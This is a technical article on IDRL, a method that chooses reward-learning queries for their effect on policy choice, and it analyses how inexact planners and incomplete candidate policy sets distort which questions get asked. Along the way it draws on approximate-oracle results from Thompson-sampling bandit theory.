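# Planner error and candidate policy sets in decision-aware reward queries

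## How a query is chosen for its effect on the policy

Reward learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program estimates from a person's answers how good different outcomes are, then looks for behaviour that scores well on that estimate. Engineers use it when nobody can write the score by hand. A driving score, for example, has to weigh safety, comfort and efficiency against one another. Lindner (2023), in *Algorithmic Foundations for Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, cites work by Knox and colleagues in which many published attempts to write such a score failed basic consistency checks.

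Answering questions takes a person's time, so the choice of questions matters. Many methods choose the questions whose answers give the most information about the reward itself. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes the task as spending a limited annotation budget on the comparisons that most improve the reward model's accuracy. *CRED* (2026), which learns from comparisons of trajectories (sequences of states and actions), selects the pair with the highest expected information about the weights that define the reward.

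The program picks a decision-aware query for its likely effect on the choice of policy, a narrower purpose than learning the reward itself. A policy is a rule that gives an action for each state. The two purposes often favor the same queries, but *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) describes how they can differ. Once a learner knows that one action is better than another in some state, it may not need the exact rewards there to find a good policy, though it may need more queries to learn the reward itself. *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* (Wilde, Kulic and Smith, 2020) had already criticized other techniques for considering only the weights and not the paths a robot would take.

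Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021) generalized the decision-aware idea in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*. Their algorithm, IDRL, samples possible rewards, computes a good policy for each, and chooses the query that best separates those policies. This requires solving a planning problem many times, and most of what can go wrong with IDRL starts in that planning.

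### The setting

The standard model is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which each action leads from one state to another, a distribution over starting states, a discount factor γ below 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and a reward r(s) for each state. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the program observes the reward as it goes. Lindner and colleagues instead assume that the program can easily try things out in the environment but learns about the reward only by putting a query q to a person and receiving an answer y. The query might ask the person to rate one state or a whole trajectory, or to compare two.

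Visitation frequencies connect a policy to its score. The visitation frequency of a state under a policy π is the expected discounted time that the policy spends there:

$$f^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,\mathbf{1}\{s_t=s\}\Big]$$

The return of the policy, meaning its expected discounted total reward, is the inner product of these frequencies with the rewards:

$$G(\pi)=\sum_{s} f^{\pi}(s)\,r(s)=\langle \mathbf{f}^{\pi},\mathbf{r}\rangle$$

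The frequencies depend on the policy and how the environment responds to it. The person's preferences affect the return only through r. So once the program has a policy's frequencies, it can compute that policy's return under any new guess about the reward without another simulation.

A policy's regret is the optimal policy's return minus its own, both under the same reward. Lindner and colleagues judge their experiments mostly by regret under the true reward, which they know because they simulate the person.

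Since the program does not know the reward, it keeps a probability distribution over reward functions, the reward posterior. It starts from a prior and applies Bayes' rule after each answer. If D stands for all the questions and answers so far, the update is

$$P(r \mid D\cup\{(q,y)\})\;\propto\;P(y\mid r,q)\,P(r\mid D)$$

The last component is a planner, any procedure that takes a reward function and returns a policy meant to be optimal for it. Planners vary considerably in reliability. For a small problem with known transition probabilities, Lindner gives a linear program whose variables are the visitation frequencies. Solving it gives the exact optimal frequencies, and normalising them gives the policy. This is infeasible for large or continuous problems, so people use reinforcement learning with neural networks, which often works well but can lose the guarantee of converging to the optimal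 policy.

### One round of IDRL

A round begins with a candidate set, the finite set of policies that the query rule will compare. IDRL builds this set by Thompson sampling. It repeatedly draws a reward function from the posterior and plans as if that function were the true reward, so each policy in the set is optimal, or nearly optimal, for some reward that is plausible given the answers so far. With a good planner, the chance of drawing a policy matches the posterior probability that it is the best one. Lindner and colleagues used five draws in most of their experiments and renewed the set every round unless they were testing something else.

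Next, the program looks for the two candidates whose difference in return is most uncertain. Write Ĝ(π) for the program's belief about the return of π, which follows from the reward posterior, and Π_c for the candidate set. The rule is

$$(\pi_1,\pi_2)\in\operatorname*{argmax}_{\pi,\pi'\in\Pi_c} H\big(\hat G(\pi)-\hat G(\pi')\mid D\big)$$

where H is entropy, a measure of how spread out a belief is. The program then goes through a list Q_c of possible queries and picks the one whose answer should do most to narrow down that difference:

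$$q^{*}\in\operatorname*{argmax}_{q\in Q_c} I\big(\hat G(\pi_1)-\hat G(\pi_2);\,(q,\hat y)\mid D\big)$$

Here ŷ is the program's uncertain prediction of the answer, and I is the information gain, the expected drop in entropy from seeing the answer. After the person answers, the program updates the posterior and starts the next round with either new candidates or the old ones.

Both rules become simple when the reward posterior is Gaussian. Suppose the rewards of the states have mean μ and covariance matrix Σ, and let v be the difference in visitation frequencies between two policies, $v=\mathbf{f}^{\pi}-\mathbf{f}^{\pi'}$. The difference in return is then vᵀr, which is Gaussian too:

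$$\hat G(\pi)-\hat G(\pi')\sim\mathcal N\big(v^{\top}\mu,\;v^{\top}\Sigma v\big)$$

The entropy of a Gaussian, ½ log(2πe × variance), grows with its variance. The pair to choose is therefore the one with the largest variance, vᵀΣv, and the best query is the one that leaves the smallest variance.

That second calculation has a closed form for any query whose answer is a weighted sum of rewards plus Gaussian noise, y = cᵀr + ε, with noise variance σ². The standard rule for conditioning a Gaussian gives

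$$\text{reduction in variance}=\frac{(v^{\top}\Sigma c)^2}{c^{\top}\Sigma c+\sigma^2}$$

The formula does not contain the answer y, so the program can rank every query before asking any. The vector c can represent several kinds of query. It has a single 1 for rating one state, a 1 for each state visited for rating a trajectory, and a 1 and a −1 for comparing two states. Real comparisons produce only a preference for one side, and Lindner and colleagues approximate the resulting noise as Gaussian. They also built a version with a neural network as the reward model, which keeps the same formulas by using a Gaussian approximation over the last layer's weights.

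Neither rule uses the mean vᵀμ. Both therefore rank a pair with a mean difference of 10 and a standard deviation of 2 above a pair with a mean difference of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, although the better policy is in doubt only in the second pair. The rules rely on the planner to keep pairs like the first out of the candidate set, which it normally does because a policy that is almost certainly worse than another is seldom optimal for a sampled reward.

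### Four foods and two questions

Lindner and colleagues illustrate the method with a small gridworld in which a robot collects food for a person. The robot can move for only four time steps, and walls block some paths. The grid contains a cherry, a pear, an apple and some corn. More food is always better, but the robot does not know how much the person likes each item, so it can ask for ratings. Only two routes could be the best. One collects the cherry and the apple, and the other collects the cherry and the corn.

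When the program subtracts one return from the other, the cherry cancels:

$$\hat G(\pi_1)-\hat G(\pi_2)=\big(\hat r_{\text{cherry}}+\hat r_{\text{apple}}\big)-\big(\hat r_{\text{cherry}}+\hat r_{\text{corn}}\big)=\hat r_{\text{apple}}-\hat r_{\text{corn}}$$

An example with invented numbers shows how the rules apply here. Suppose the four rewards are independent, each with mean 5 and variance 1, and the person's ratings have almost no noise. Ignoring discounting, v is 1 for the apple, −1 for the corn and 0 for everything else, so vᵀΣv is 2. For each possible query, the table gives the variance of the answer and the variance that would remain in the difference between the routes after that answer. In this Gaussian case, a rule that maximises information about the reward would choose the query whose answer has the largest variance.

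| Question | Variance of the answer | Variance left in the return difference |
|---|---|---|
| Rate the cherry | 1 | 2 |
| Rate the pear | 1 | 2 |
| Rate the apple | 1 | 1 |
| Rate the corn | 1 | 1 |
| Compare cherry and pear | 2 | 2 |
| Compare apple and corn, with a numerical answer | 2 | 0 |

A rule that chooses queries to learn the reward does not favor the apple over the pear, and it ends up asking about all four foods. IDRL needs only two queries, the apple and then the corn, to reduce the variance to zero and identify the better route. Noisy ratings would increase the number of queries, since with a noise variance of 0.25 the apple rating leaves a variance of 1.2 instead of 1.

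A cherry rating is useless here partly because the rewards are independent. If the program's prior linked liking cherries with liking apples but not with liking corn, vᵀΣc would no longer be zero for the cherry, and a cherry rating would give information about which route is better. A state that every candidate visits equally often can still be worth asking about when its reward is correlated with rewards that affect the choice between candidates.

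Lindner and colleagues tested the same idea in several small simulated environments. One is a chain of twenty states, and in the first ten, both actions push the agent to the right. The policy therefore has almost no effect on how long the agent spends in those ten states, and queries about their rewards are mostly wasted. In another, the agent chooses between a path where every state has a reward of 0.8 and a path with a higher peak but a lower average, then moves at random along the chosen path. A method that looks for the highest reward queries the peak, but the right choice depends on the average. Over 30 random seeds, IDRL reached lower regret with fewer queries in these environments than the methods it was compared with. Its reward model was usually less accurate over the whole state space, as one would expect if its queries focused on the rewards that affect the choice of policy. In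 a simulated driving task, though, it did only slightly better than a rule that selects queries for information about the reward.

### Why the rules track returns and not the best policy's identity

Lindner and colleagues consider a more direct approach, choosing the query that gives the most information about which policy is optimal, but they give two reasons against it.

One reason to use a finite set of candidate policies is that the program would otherwise need a probability for every possible policy. The paper's test gridworld has 100 states and 5 actions, which makes 5¹⁰⁰ deterministic policies, or about 8 × 10⁶⁹. A finite candidate set leaves out nearly all of them.

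The other reason, which would hold even with unlimited computing power, is that knowing which policy is best is worth little if the contenders earn nearly the same. Suppose two routes differ by a hundredth of a point and the program has not determined which is better. A rule that tries to identify the best policy could use many queries on this pair, even though the regret from choosing the wrong route is at most a hundredth of a point. A rule that uses the difference in return ranks the pair low, because the variance of that difference is small when two policies are nearly equal.

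The second rule depends on the difference between the two returns, not on each return separately. A precise rating of the cherry would reduce the uncertainty about both routes' returns but would not help choose between them.

### Where the planner enters

The planner first produces the candidate policies, running once on each sampled reward. In the small environments, Lindner and colleagues could use an exact method, either linear programming or a table of every deterministic policy. For the driving task, they used a numerical optimiser backed by a table of policies computed beforehand. For simulated robots, they used augmented random search, which tries random changes to a policy's parameters and moves towards those that score better. They describe the policies this step produces as "approximately optimal".

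Both selection rules depend on the planner's output, because v is the difference between the visitation frequencies of two planned policies. In larger environments, the program estimates those frequencies by running each policy and recording the states it visits, which adds some sampling error.

After the last query, the planner runs again on the posterior mean of the reward to produce the policy that will be used. Because return is linear in the reward, the policy with the highest return under the mean reward also has the highest expected return over the posterior. This final run does not use the candidate set, so it can produce a policy that was never a candidate, provided the answers happened to give enough information about the states where that policy differs from the others.

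The argument for the selection rules depends on what Π_c contains. Lindner and colleagues write that, "Assuming a set of optimal policies is contained in Π_c", reducing the uncertainty about return differences within the set will quickly identify an optimal policy. Lindner's thesis words the condition as "Assuming Π_c contains an optimal policy". The algorithm does not check this condition, which can fail by chance even in the food gridworld. If the apple and the corn are equally likely to be the better food, the same route is optimal under all five sampled rewards one time in sixteen, and the program then has only one policy and nothing to compare it with.

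The loop has three weak points. First, the planner may return a policy that earns less than the best one for the reward it received. This loss is the planner error. Second, the best policy may be missing from the candidates. The set's coverage error is the largest return lost, over all rewards still possible, by using the best policy in the set instead of the best policy overall. Third, the candidates may collapse, which means that they become nearly identical while the answers so far still leave clearly different policies plausible. In that case vᵀΣv is close to zero for every pair, however much the program has yet to learn. An obvious remedy for stale or missing candidates is replanning, which means running the planner again after new answers to renew the set, but this takes a lot of computation. Lindner and colleagues name the computation required as the main practical limitation of IDRL,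 which took about 40 hours on a simulated swimming robot where simpler query rules took two or three.

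## What an inexact planner does to the choice of query

IDRL runs its planner several times before each question, so a planning mistake can affect which question the person gets long before it affects the final policy. For a reward r, write G_r(π) for the return of policy π under r, and A(r) for the policy the planner returns. The planner error is

$$e(r)=\max_{\pi}G_r(\pi)-G_r(A(r))$$

Its effect on the queries depends on how large it is and on whether it recurs when the planner runs again.

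### Random and systematic error

A planner error is random if another run on the same reward could return a better policy, as with errors made by augmented random search. Running the planner several times reduces such errors. If one run in five fails, three independent runs all fail with probability 0.008, and the program can score all three policies on the reward it is planning for and keep the best.

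The error is systematic if the planner never returns certain policies, however often it runs. Engineers often impose such limits on purpose. In Lindner and colleagues' driving simulation, a policy consists of five actions, each held for ten time steps, so the car cannot brake for three steps and then steer. Their simulated swimmer can only use policies that are linear in a set of features. Their four-legged robot can only switch between pre-trained policies for walking in four directions.

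The same optimiser can make either kind of error. L-BFGS, the numerical method that computes the driving policies, improves a starting plan by following the slope of the return until no small change helps, so it can stop at a mediocre plan. Its failures vary when the starting points are random, but a fixed starting point can reproduce the same failure every time.

The neural-network version of IDRL has a further source of error, which depends on the order of its training updates. It keeps three candidate policies and trains each for ten million steps, split into 100 updates. Each update samples a new reward but continues training the existing policy. The policy therefore trains on each sampled reward for only 100,000 steps and may still reflect rewards from earlier updates.

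Some of the damage has nothing to do with queries. Let r be the true reward, r̄ the posterior mean, π* the optimal policy under r, and π̄ the policy from the final planning run. Splitting r into r̄ and the remainder gives

$$\langle \mathbf f^{\pi^*}-\mathbf f^{\bar\pi},\mathbf r\rangle\;\le\;\langle \mathbf f^{\pi^*}-\mathbf f^{\bar\pi},\mathbf r-\bar{\mathbf r}\rangle+e(\bar r)$$

The left side is the final regret. Better queries can reduce the first term on the right, but the planner's error in the second term remains even when the reward is known perfectly.

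Published results can hide this second term. Where Lindner and colleagues do not know the optimal policy, they measure regret against a policy trained on the true reward. If the planner falls short by the same amount in both cases, the two losses cancel and the measured regret is zero. We can therefore learn little from their results on the larger simulated robots about how much return the planner loses.

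### A small loss in return with a large change in visits

The planner error compares two policies under a single reward. The query rule uses the whole difference v between their visitation frequencies, which can be large even when the error is tiny.

Suppose an agent must choose between two rooms and will spend ten units of discounted time in whichever it enters. Under the sampled reward, the left room gives a reward of 1.00 per unit of time and the right room gives 0.99. The optimal policy goes left and gets a return of 10. A planner that sends the agent right gets 9.9, an error of only one percent, but its policy's visitation frequencies differ from the optimal policy's by 10 in each room, the largest difference possible.

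Suppose the posterior treats the two rewards as independent, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. The variance of the return difference is then 10² × 0.25 + 10² × 0.25 = 50, so its standard deviation is about 7.1. A planning error of 0.1 has replaced one policy with another whose return could easily differ by 7 under a different plausible reward.

If two policies were exactly tied for optimal, the planner error would be zero, but their visits could still differ completely. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) describes it as well known that one objective can have several optimal policies, which typically visit different states or take different actions.

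This does not always lead to a bad question. In the two-room example, the program does not know which room is better, so the pair is worth asking about. The mistake changes how often each policy appears among the candidates, so that frequency no longer matches the probability that the policy is best. When its error is small, the planner still returns a policy that is nearly optimal for some plausible reward. The query rule has a more serious problem when a policy is bad under every plausible reward.

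### How the variance rule amplifies a bad plan

IDRL's first step ranks pairs by variance alone, so it depends on the planner to keep hopeless policies out. Suppose the planner returns two sound policies, A and B, and a faulty one, C. These invented numbers describe what the program believes about their returns:

| Pair | Mean lead of A | Standard deviation | Variance | Chance that A is worse | Expected loss from using A |
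|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.04 | 31% | 0.040 |
| A and C | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 in 3.5 million | 0.00000005 |

The difference between A and C has 25 times the variance of the difference between A and B, so the program prefers to compare A and C. It could also pair C with B. Whatever the correlation between the two differences, the standard deviation for B and C lies between 0.8 and 1.2, so the selected pair always includes C. IDRL's second step then chooses the question that best measures how far behind C is, although the program already assigns a probability close to 1 to C being worse.

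This could take many questions. Suppose C stays in the candidate set and each answer measures the difference between A and C directly, with a noise variance of 1. After n answers the variance of that difference is 1/(1 + n), so it takes 24 answers to reduce it to 0.04. During that time the program may learn nothing about whether A is better than B, unless the rewards involved are correlated.

A bad policy is also likely to have an uncertain return, because it may visit states that no sound policy visits and about which the program has probably made few queries. Earlier queries have already reduced the uncertainty about the sound policies, so the variance rule can become more sensitive to a faulty candidate as learning continues.

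How long the problem lasts depends on the type of error. If C came from a random failure and the program renews its candidates every round, C may waste only one question. A systematic failure that keeps producing C can waste many. If one planning run in twenty fails this badly at random, at least one faulty policy will appear in about 23% of rounds with five candidates and 64% of rounds with twenty. Adding candidates makes the set more likely to include a good policy, but also more likely to include a bad one that the variance rule could select.

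The example needs a large planning error. Suppose the planner never loses more than ε under the reward it receives, and that A leads C by m on average, with standard deviation s. The planner can return C only for a sampled reward under which A leads by at most ε. The probability of drawing such a reward is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\varepsilon-m}{s}\right)$$

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. With m = 5, s = 1 and ε = 0.1, this is about one in two million. With ε = 3 it is 2.3%. The average planner error is therefore a poor guide to the danger. A planner that loses 0.1 every time is fairly safe here, while one that usually loses nothing but occasionally loses 5 can control the choice of question. The same bound on the worst error would also have to enter any guarantee about how well the candidates cover the possible rewards.

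### Weighing the expected loss

One alternative is to ask how much the program expects to lose by using the policy that currently looks better. If that policy leads by m on average and the difference has standard deviation s, the expected loss relative to choosing the better of the two with full knowledge is

$$L(m,s)=s\,\varphi(m/s)-m\,\Phi(-m/s)$$

where φ is the standard normal density. This is also the most that learning the true difference could save on average. The last column of the table gives the result. The sound pair scores about 740,000 times higher than the pair with C, so a rule based on L would ask about A and B. This applies to whole policies the point that Bajgar and colleagues make about single actions.

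A simpler safeguard is to remove policies that trail the leader by more than, say, three standard deviations, then apply the variance rule to the rest. This would remove C, which trails by five standard deviations, and keep B, which trails by half of one. Lindner and colleagues describe a related idea when they compare IDRL with RAGE, a bandit algorithm by Fiez and colleagues. RAGE keeps a set of plausible choices and steadily reduces how far any of them can fall short of the best. IDRL builds its set from Thompson samples without such a filter.

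Both safeguards rely on the posterior mean, so an overconfident posterior could lead the program to discard a good policy. Errors in the mean affect the variance rule less, so an engineer who trusts the planner more than the reward model might reasonably keep that rule.

A rule can include regret and still fail to protect against a faulty plan. *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret* scores a pair of policies by how badly each performs under the reward for which the program planned the other. It then multiplies the total by the posterior probabilities of the two rewards. Lindner and colleagues tested a version that measures regret as a difference in return. If the program planned A for reward r_A and C for reward r_C, the unweighted score is

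$$\big[G_{r_A}(A)-G_{r_A}(C)\big]+\big[G_{r_C}(C)-G_{r_C}(A)\big]$$

With an exact planner, neither bracket can be negative. Suppose instead that C is faulty, and that A beats it by 5.8 under r_A and by 4.6 under r_C, for a score of 5.8 − 4.6 = 1.2. For the sound pair, A might beat B by 0.2 under r_A, and B might beat A by 0.1 under r_B, for a score of 0.3. The faulty pair again scores higher. If its two leads were swapped, it would score −1.2 and lose, so the outcome depends on chance.

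The probability weights do not solve this, because the reward r_C may be plausible even though the plan made for it is bad. The program needs to evaluate the policy C under the whole posterior, as L does.

### Thompson sampling with an approximate planner

Researchers have studied inexact planners most closely in multi-armed bandits. There, a program repeatedly chooses one of several options, called arms, and observes a random payoff from it. Regret here is the total shortfall over all T rounds. With Thompson sampling, the program draws a possible mean payoff for each arm from its posterior and passes these numbers to an oracle, the bandit literature's name for a planner, which chooses an arm. In combinatorial bandits, the program chooses a set of arms, and the best set may be too hard to find exactly.

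*Thompson Sampling for Combinatorial Semi-Bandits* (Wang and Chen, 2018) proves that regret grows only with the logarithm of T when the oracle is exact. It also shows that this guarantee can fail with an approximate oracle, even for three ordinary arms.

Arms 1, 2 and 3 in Wang and Chen's counterexample have mean payoffs of 0.9, 0.82 and 0.7. The oracle must return an arm worth at least 80% of the best one, according to the numbers it receives. It checks the arms in the unhelpful order 3, 2, 1 and returns the first that qualifies. Since the oracle guarantees only 80%, Wang and Chen measure regret against 80% of the best mean, which is 0.72. Arm 3 falls short of this by 0.02 per round, while arm 2 exceeds it by 0.10.

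With some fixed positive probability, the program plays arms 2 and 3 many times at the start and never plays arm 1. Its samples then stay between 0.81 and 0.83 for arm 2 and between 0.69 and 0.71 for arm 3. It has no data on arm 1, so that arm's sample is uniform between 0 and 1.

Even if arm 1's sample is 1, the 80% requirement is only 0.8, and arm 2 meets it. The oracle therefore never returns arm 1. Whenever arm 1's sample is below 0.8625, arm 3 qualifies as well, because 80% of 0.8625 is 0.69, and the oracle returns arm 3. So the program plays arm 3 in at least 86.25% of rounds and arm 2 in at most 13.75%. Its expected regret per round is at least

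$$0.8625\times0.02-0.1375\times0.10=0.0035$$

That comes to 3,500 over a million rounds, and it grows in proportion to T. The oracle can return arm 1 for some inputs, but those inputs no longer occur in the state the program has reached. A high sample for arm 1 only moves the choice from arm 3 to arm 2, so the program never gathers the evidence that would correct its belief. Wang and Chen note that their result does not contradict guarantees for Bayesian regret, which averages over problems drawn from the prior.

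The oracle is artificial, since a program with three arms could just pick the largest sample. *The Hardness Analysis of Thompson Sampling for Combinatorial Semi-bandits with Greedy Oracle* (Kong, Yang and colleagues, 2021) studies a common approximation instead, a greedy oracle that builds a set one item at a time, always adding the item that raises the expected reward most. The paper measures regret against the set this oracle would choose given the true means. That regret grows at most in proportion to log T/Δ², where Δ is a gap in reward between the greedy choice and an alternative at some step, and the paper gives a problem in which it grows at least that fast.

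In that problem, the program picks two of four items. The greedy oracle should start with item 2, worth 0.5 alone, but item 3 is worth almost as much, 0.5 − Δ. Telling them apart takes a number of tries proportional to log T/Δ². Every pair that contains item 3 is worth at least 0.008 + 0.52Δ less than the greedy pair, so each try with item 3 loses at least that much. In an ordinary bandit, a try loses only Δ, which cancels one Δ in the denominator and leaves a total loss proportional to log T/Δ. If Δ is 0.001, a try here loses at least 0.0085 instead of 0.001. The greedy pair is worth 0.892, less than the best pair's 0.97.

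*When Combinatorial Thompson Sampling meets Approximation Regret* (Perrault, 2023) identifies a wider class of oracles for which Thompson sampling recovers the log T/Δ rate. The oracle must solve one or more smaller problems exactly and build its answer from their solutions. A weighted sum of the losses on the smaller problems must also bound the loss on the original problem. Perrault calls this condition REDUCE2EXACT.

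In vertex cover, for example, the task is to choose a set of points in a network with the lowest total weight, so that every link touches at least one chosen point. The oracle first allows each point to count as 0, ½ or 1 and solves that easier problem exactly. It then selects every point with a value of at least ½, which gives a total weight of at most twice the optimum. Perrault shows that the condition also holds for greedy maximisation when returns diminish, and for standard approximations for placing warehouses, cutting a network in two and the travelling salesman problem. The faster rate does not contradict the lower bound of Kong and colleagues, because Perrault measures regret against a fixed fraction of the true optimum rather than against the greedy answer.

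Upper-confidence methods need no such condition. Instead of random samples, they give the oracle an optimistic estimate for each arm, one that is very likely to be at least as high as the true mean. Suppose the oracle guarantees a fraction α of the optimum. Write R(S, μ) for the expected reward of a set S when the means are μ, S* for the best set, S_t for the set actually played, and μ̄ for the optimistic estimates. If higher means never reduce the reward, then

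$$\alpha R(S^*,\mu)\le\alpha R(S^*,\bar\mu)\le R(S_t,\bar\mu)$$

The first step uses optimism and the second uses the oracle's guarantee. The regret in that round is therefore at most R(S_t, μ̄) − R(S_t, μ), which depends only on errors about the arms just played, and playing those arms reduces the errors. Kong and colleagues explain that Thompson sampling lacks the first step because a sample can fall below the true mean. Without that step, the bound also contains the error about the best set, which the program may never play.

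The counterexample shows how limited this tolerance is. If the untried arm 1 is given its highest possible value, 1, arm 3 needs an estimate of 0.8 to qualify, and after enough tries it seldom has one. The oracle then keeps returning arm 2, which beats the 0.72 benchmark but yields 0.08 less reward per round than arm 1, so the upper-confidence method meets its guarantee without ever finding the best arm. *Oracle-Efficient Combinatorial Semi-Bandits* (2025) gives a similar guarantee for a method that rarely calls an approximate oracle. The method's regret against the reduced benchmark grows roughly with the square root of T.

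### What carries over to reward queries

In these bandits, the program learns only about the arms it plays. A reward query, however, is separate from the policy. A robot can ask how much someone likes corn without planning a route to the corn, and the answer updates the estimated return of every route that passes it. Lindner and colleagues connect reward queries to a different bandit problem, the transductive linear bandit, in which the program can measure items from one set and must choose between items in another.

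Another difference is that bandit regret sums the losses from every round, while IDRL is evaluated only on the policy it returns at the end. A poor candidate policy wastes a query if it misdirects the query rule, but the robot never has to execute that policy. The rates in T are therefore not estimates of IDRL's final regret.

The 80% guarantee does not carry over directly either. Adding 10 to the reward of every arm in the counterexample leaves the differences between arms unchanged, but all three arms would then meet the 80% requirement. A program that learns only from comparisons between trajectories of equal length cannot detect such a constant, so a percentage of the optimal return has no fixed meaning in that setting. Measuring planner error as a difference in return avoids this problem.

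The self-reinforcing omission does carry over. Suppose three routes end at separate places worth 0.9, 0.82 and 0.7, and IDRL starts with an expected reward of 0.5 for each. Its candidate set now contains only routes 2 and 3. The difference v between those routes is zero at the end of route 1, so if the rewards are independent, a query there would give no information about which of the two is better, and IDRL doesn't make it. IDRL learns the other two rewards accurately and leaves its estimate for route 1 at 0.5.

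The table shows the final result with an exact planner and with the 80% rule from the counterexample, assuming the answers are accurate.

| Questions | Exact final planner | Final planner with the 80% rule |
|---|---|---|
| None about route 1 | Route 2, regret 0.08 | Route 3, regret 0.20 |
| One about route 1 | Route 1, regret 0 | Route 2, regret 0.08 |

One extra question helps in both columns, and the program could ask it without ever planning route 1, so reward learning has an easier remedy than the bandit does. IDRL's own rule would not select that question, though, because the rule uses only differences between candidates. Removing the last 0.08 requires a better planner.

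Optimism would not automatically fix this. The upper-confidence argument works because the program gathers evidence about the arms its optimistic estimates selected. For the argument to apply to a reward learner, the learner would have to ask about the states its optimistic policy visits, which is a different query rule from IDRL's.

### A lookup table for the driving simulation

In the driving simulation, Lindner and colleagues sampled 200 reward functions from the prior and planned a policy for each before learning began. They considered every pair of these policies as a possible question. They also used stored policies as a lookup table to repair bad planning runs. When the numerical solver later proposed a policy for a new reward, the program checked whether the table contained one with a higher return under that reward and, if so, used the stored policy instead.

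This check is cheap. The driving reward is a weighted sum of five features, one of them constant, so the program can score a stored policy by multiplying five weights by five feature totals. It has no need to drive the route again. If the return calculations are exact, the planner error after the check is

$$e_{\text{new}}(r)=\min\{e_{\text{solver}}(r),\,e_{\text{table}}(r)\}$$

where e_table is the loss from using the best policy in the table. The override can never make the result worse under the reward given to the planner. It works especially well against the faulty candidate C in the earlier example. If A is in the table and beats C by about 5 under the sampled reward, the program replaces C before the variance rule sees it.

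Lindner and colleagues credit the idea to *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, where Wilde, Kulic and Smith used L-BFGS for two versions of the driving task. They warned that L-BFGS could return suboptimal solutions, so they compared each result with paths prepared in advance. Their query rule used 200 sets of weights with a planned path for each, which gave 40,000 ordered pairs. For a third task, in which a mobile robot crosses a known area, their planner could always find an optimal path, and they needed only 5 to 32 stored paths for each start and goal.

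A table of 200 entries suits the driving task because many different rewards lead to much the same driving, so a policy planned for one reward is often a good substitute under another. When Wilde and colleagues sampled 3,000 sets of weights, the errors of the resulting paths clustered around a few values even though the weights varied smoothly. In a task where small changes in reward call for very different policies, a table of this size might lack good policies for many rewards.

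Wilde and colleagues' experiments also give some indirect evidence on how much plan quality matters. The rival query method, which seeks information about the weights, originally chose its questions from pairs of random paths. This worked very poorly in the mobile robot task, and they gave it the planned paths instead. Switching from random to planned paths made no difference in the driving tasks. Neither they nor Lindner and colleagues report results with and without the override, so its separate effect is unknown.

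A table of stored policies can correct some systematic errors as well as random ones. If the solver always gets stuck on one reward but finds the right policy when planning for another, the program can use the stored copy. The table cannot supply a policy that the solver never finds for any reward. In the driving task, every stored policy still consists of five actions held for ten steps each, so the table cannot include braking for three steps and then turning. If return estimates are noisy, the highest of 200 may belong to a policy that was merely lucky in simulation, so the program would need to test that policy again before replacing the solver's result.

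## What is lost when the best policy is not among the candidates

Even a perfect planner can leave the best policy out of the candidate set, because it plans only for the rewards that the program samples. The harm depends on how the program uses the set. Some methods return one of the stored policies at the end, so they can never return a missing one, however much they learn about the reward. IDRL can still find a missing policy in its final planning run, but only if its questions happened to cover the rewards that make that policy good.

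### Three policies and a question nobody asks

Suppose a robot can spend its time at one of three sites. Policy A goes to the first site and is worth 1 − w, policy B goes to the second and is worth w, and policy C goes to the third and is worth u. Neither A nor B visits the third site, so u doesn't affect their returns. The value of w is already known to be 0.5, so A and B are worth 0.5 each. The program's belief about u is Gaussian, with a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.2.

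C is the best policy if u is above 0.5, which has a posterior probability of about 31%. With an exact planner, each Thompson sample produces C with that probability. In general, if a policy is optimal in a share p of posterior samples, the chance that N independent samples all miss it is

$$P(\text{miss})=(1-p)^N$$

Five samples therefore miss C about 16% of the time. Three samples, the number of candidates in the neural-network version of IDRL, would miss it about 33% of the time.

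Suppose the samples miss C and the program then freezes the candidate set. The remaining candidates, A and B, differ in return by 1 − 2w, which is already known to be zero. By IDRL's measure there is nothing left to learn, and Lindner and colleagues allow the program to stop once it meets a convergence criterion. Even if it continued, it would not ask about u, for the same reason it ignored route 1 in the previous section.

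The final planning run uses the posterior mean, under which C is worth 0.4 and the other two policies are each worth 0.5, so it does not select C. If u is really 0.9, the regret is 0.4. One accurate answer about u would have prevented this, unless the method could return only stored policies.

A value of 0.9 would be unusual, at 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. With m = 0.1 and s = 0.2, the expected-loss formula L(m, s) from the previous section gives an average loss of 0.04 from never asking about u. With five samples, about 5% of runs both miss C and have a true u above 0.5, and the average loss in those runs is 0.13. The average loss over all runs is only 0.006, so an experiment that reports mean regret over 30 seeds could easily fail to show the problem.

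The chance of missing C also depends on when the program draws its samples. Suppose it draws them at the start, when w is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. C is then optimal only if u exceeds the larger of w and 1 − w, which happens in about 8% of samples, so five samples miss it 66% of the time. The program then asks about w and learns that it is 0.5. C becomes a serious contender only because of these answers, and by then the program has no candidate that would make it ask about u.

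In the neural-network version of IDRL, a missing policy can remove questions as well as make them look useless. That version builds its list of possible questions from clips of the current best policy and the candidates. If none of these policies goes to the third site, no clip shows it, and the program cannot ask about u. When Lindner and colleagues left the candidates' clips out of the list, results mostly got worse, although they improved on one swimming task.

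### Many policies that could be best

The table gives the chance of missing a policy for several values of p. The last column is for 200 samples, the number of policies Lindner and colleagues stored for their driving task.

| Chance that the policy is optimal | 3 samples | 5 samples | 20 samples | 200 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31% | 33% | 16% | 0.06% | almost 0 |
| 10% | 73% | 59% | 12% | almost 0 |
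| 1% | 97% | 95% | 82% | 13% |

If a policy has probability p of being best, about 3/p samples keep the chance of missing it below 5%. That is ten samples for C and 300 for a policy with a 1% chance of being best.

Low values of p are normal when the reward has many dimensions. A policy is nondominated if it is optimal for at least one reward still considered possible. Regan and Boutilier (2010), in *Robust Policy Computation in Reward-Uncertain MDPs Using Nondominated Policies*, counted these policies in small random problems with 64 states. The average was 2 with a two-dimensional reward, 10 with four dimensions, about 760 with six and about 6,100 with eight. The number of states mattered much less. When the reward depended on only two attributes of the state, going from 4 states to 64 raised the average from 3.5 to 11.

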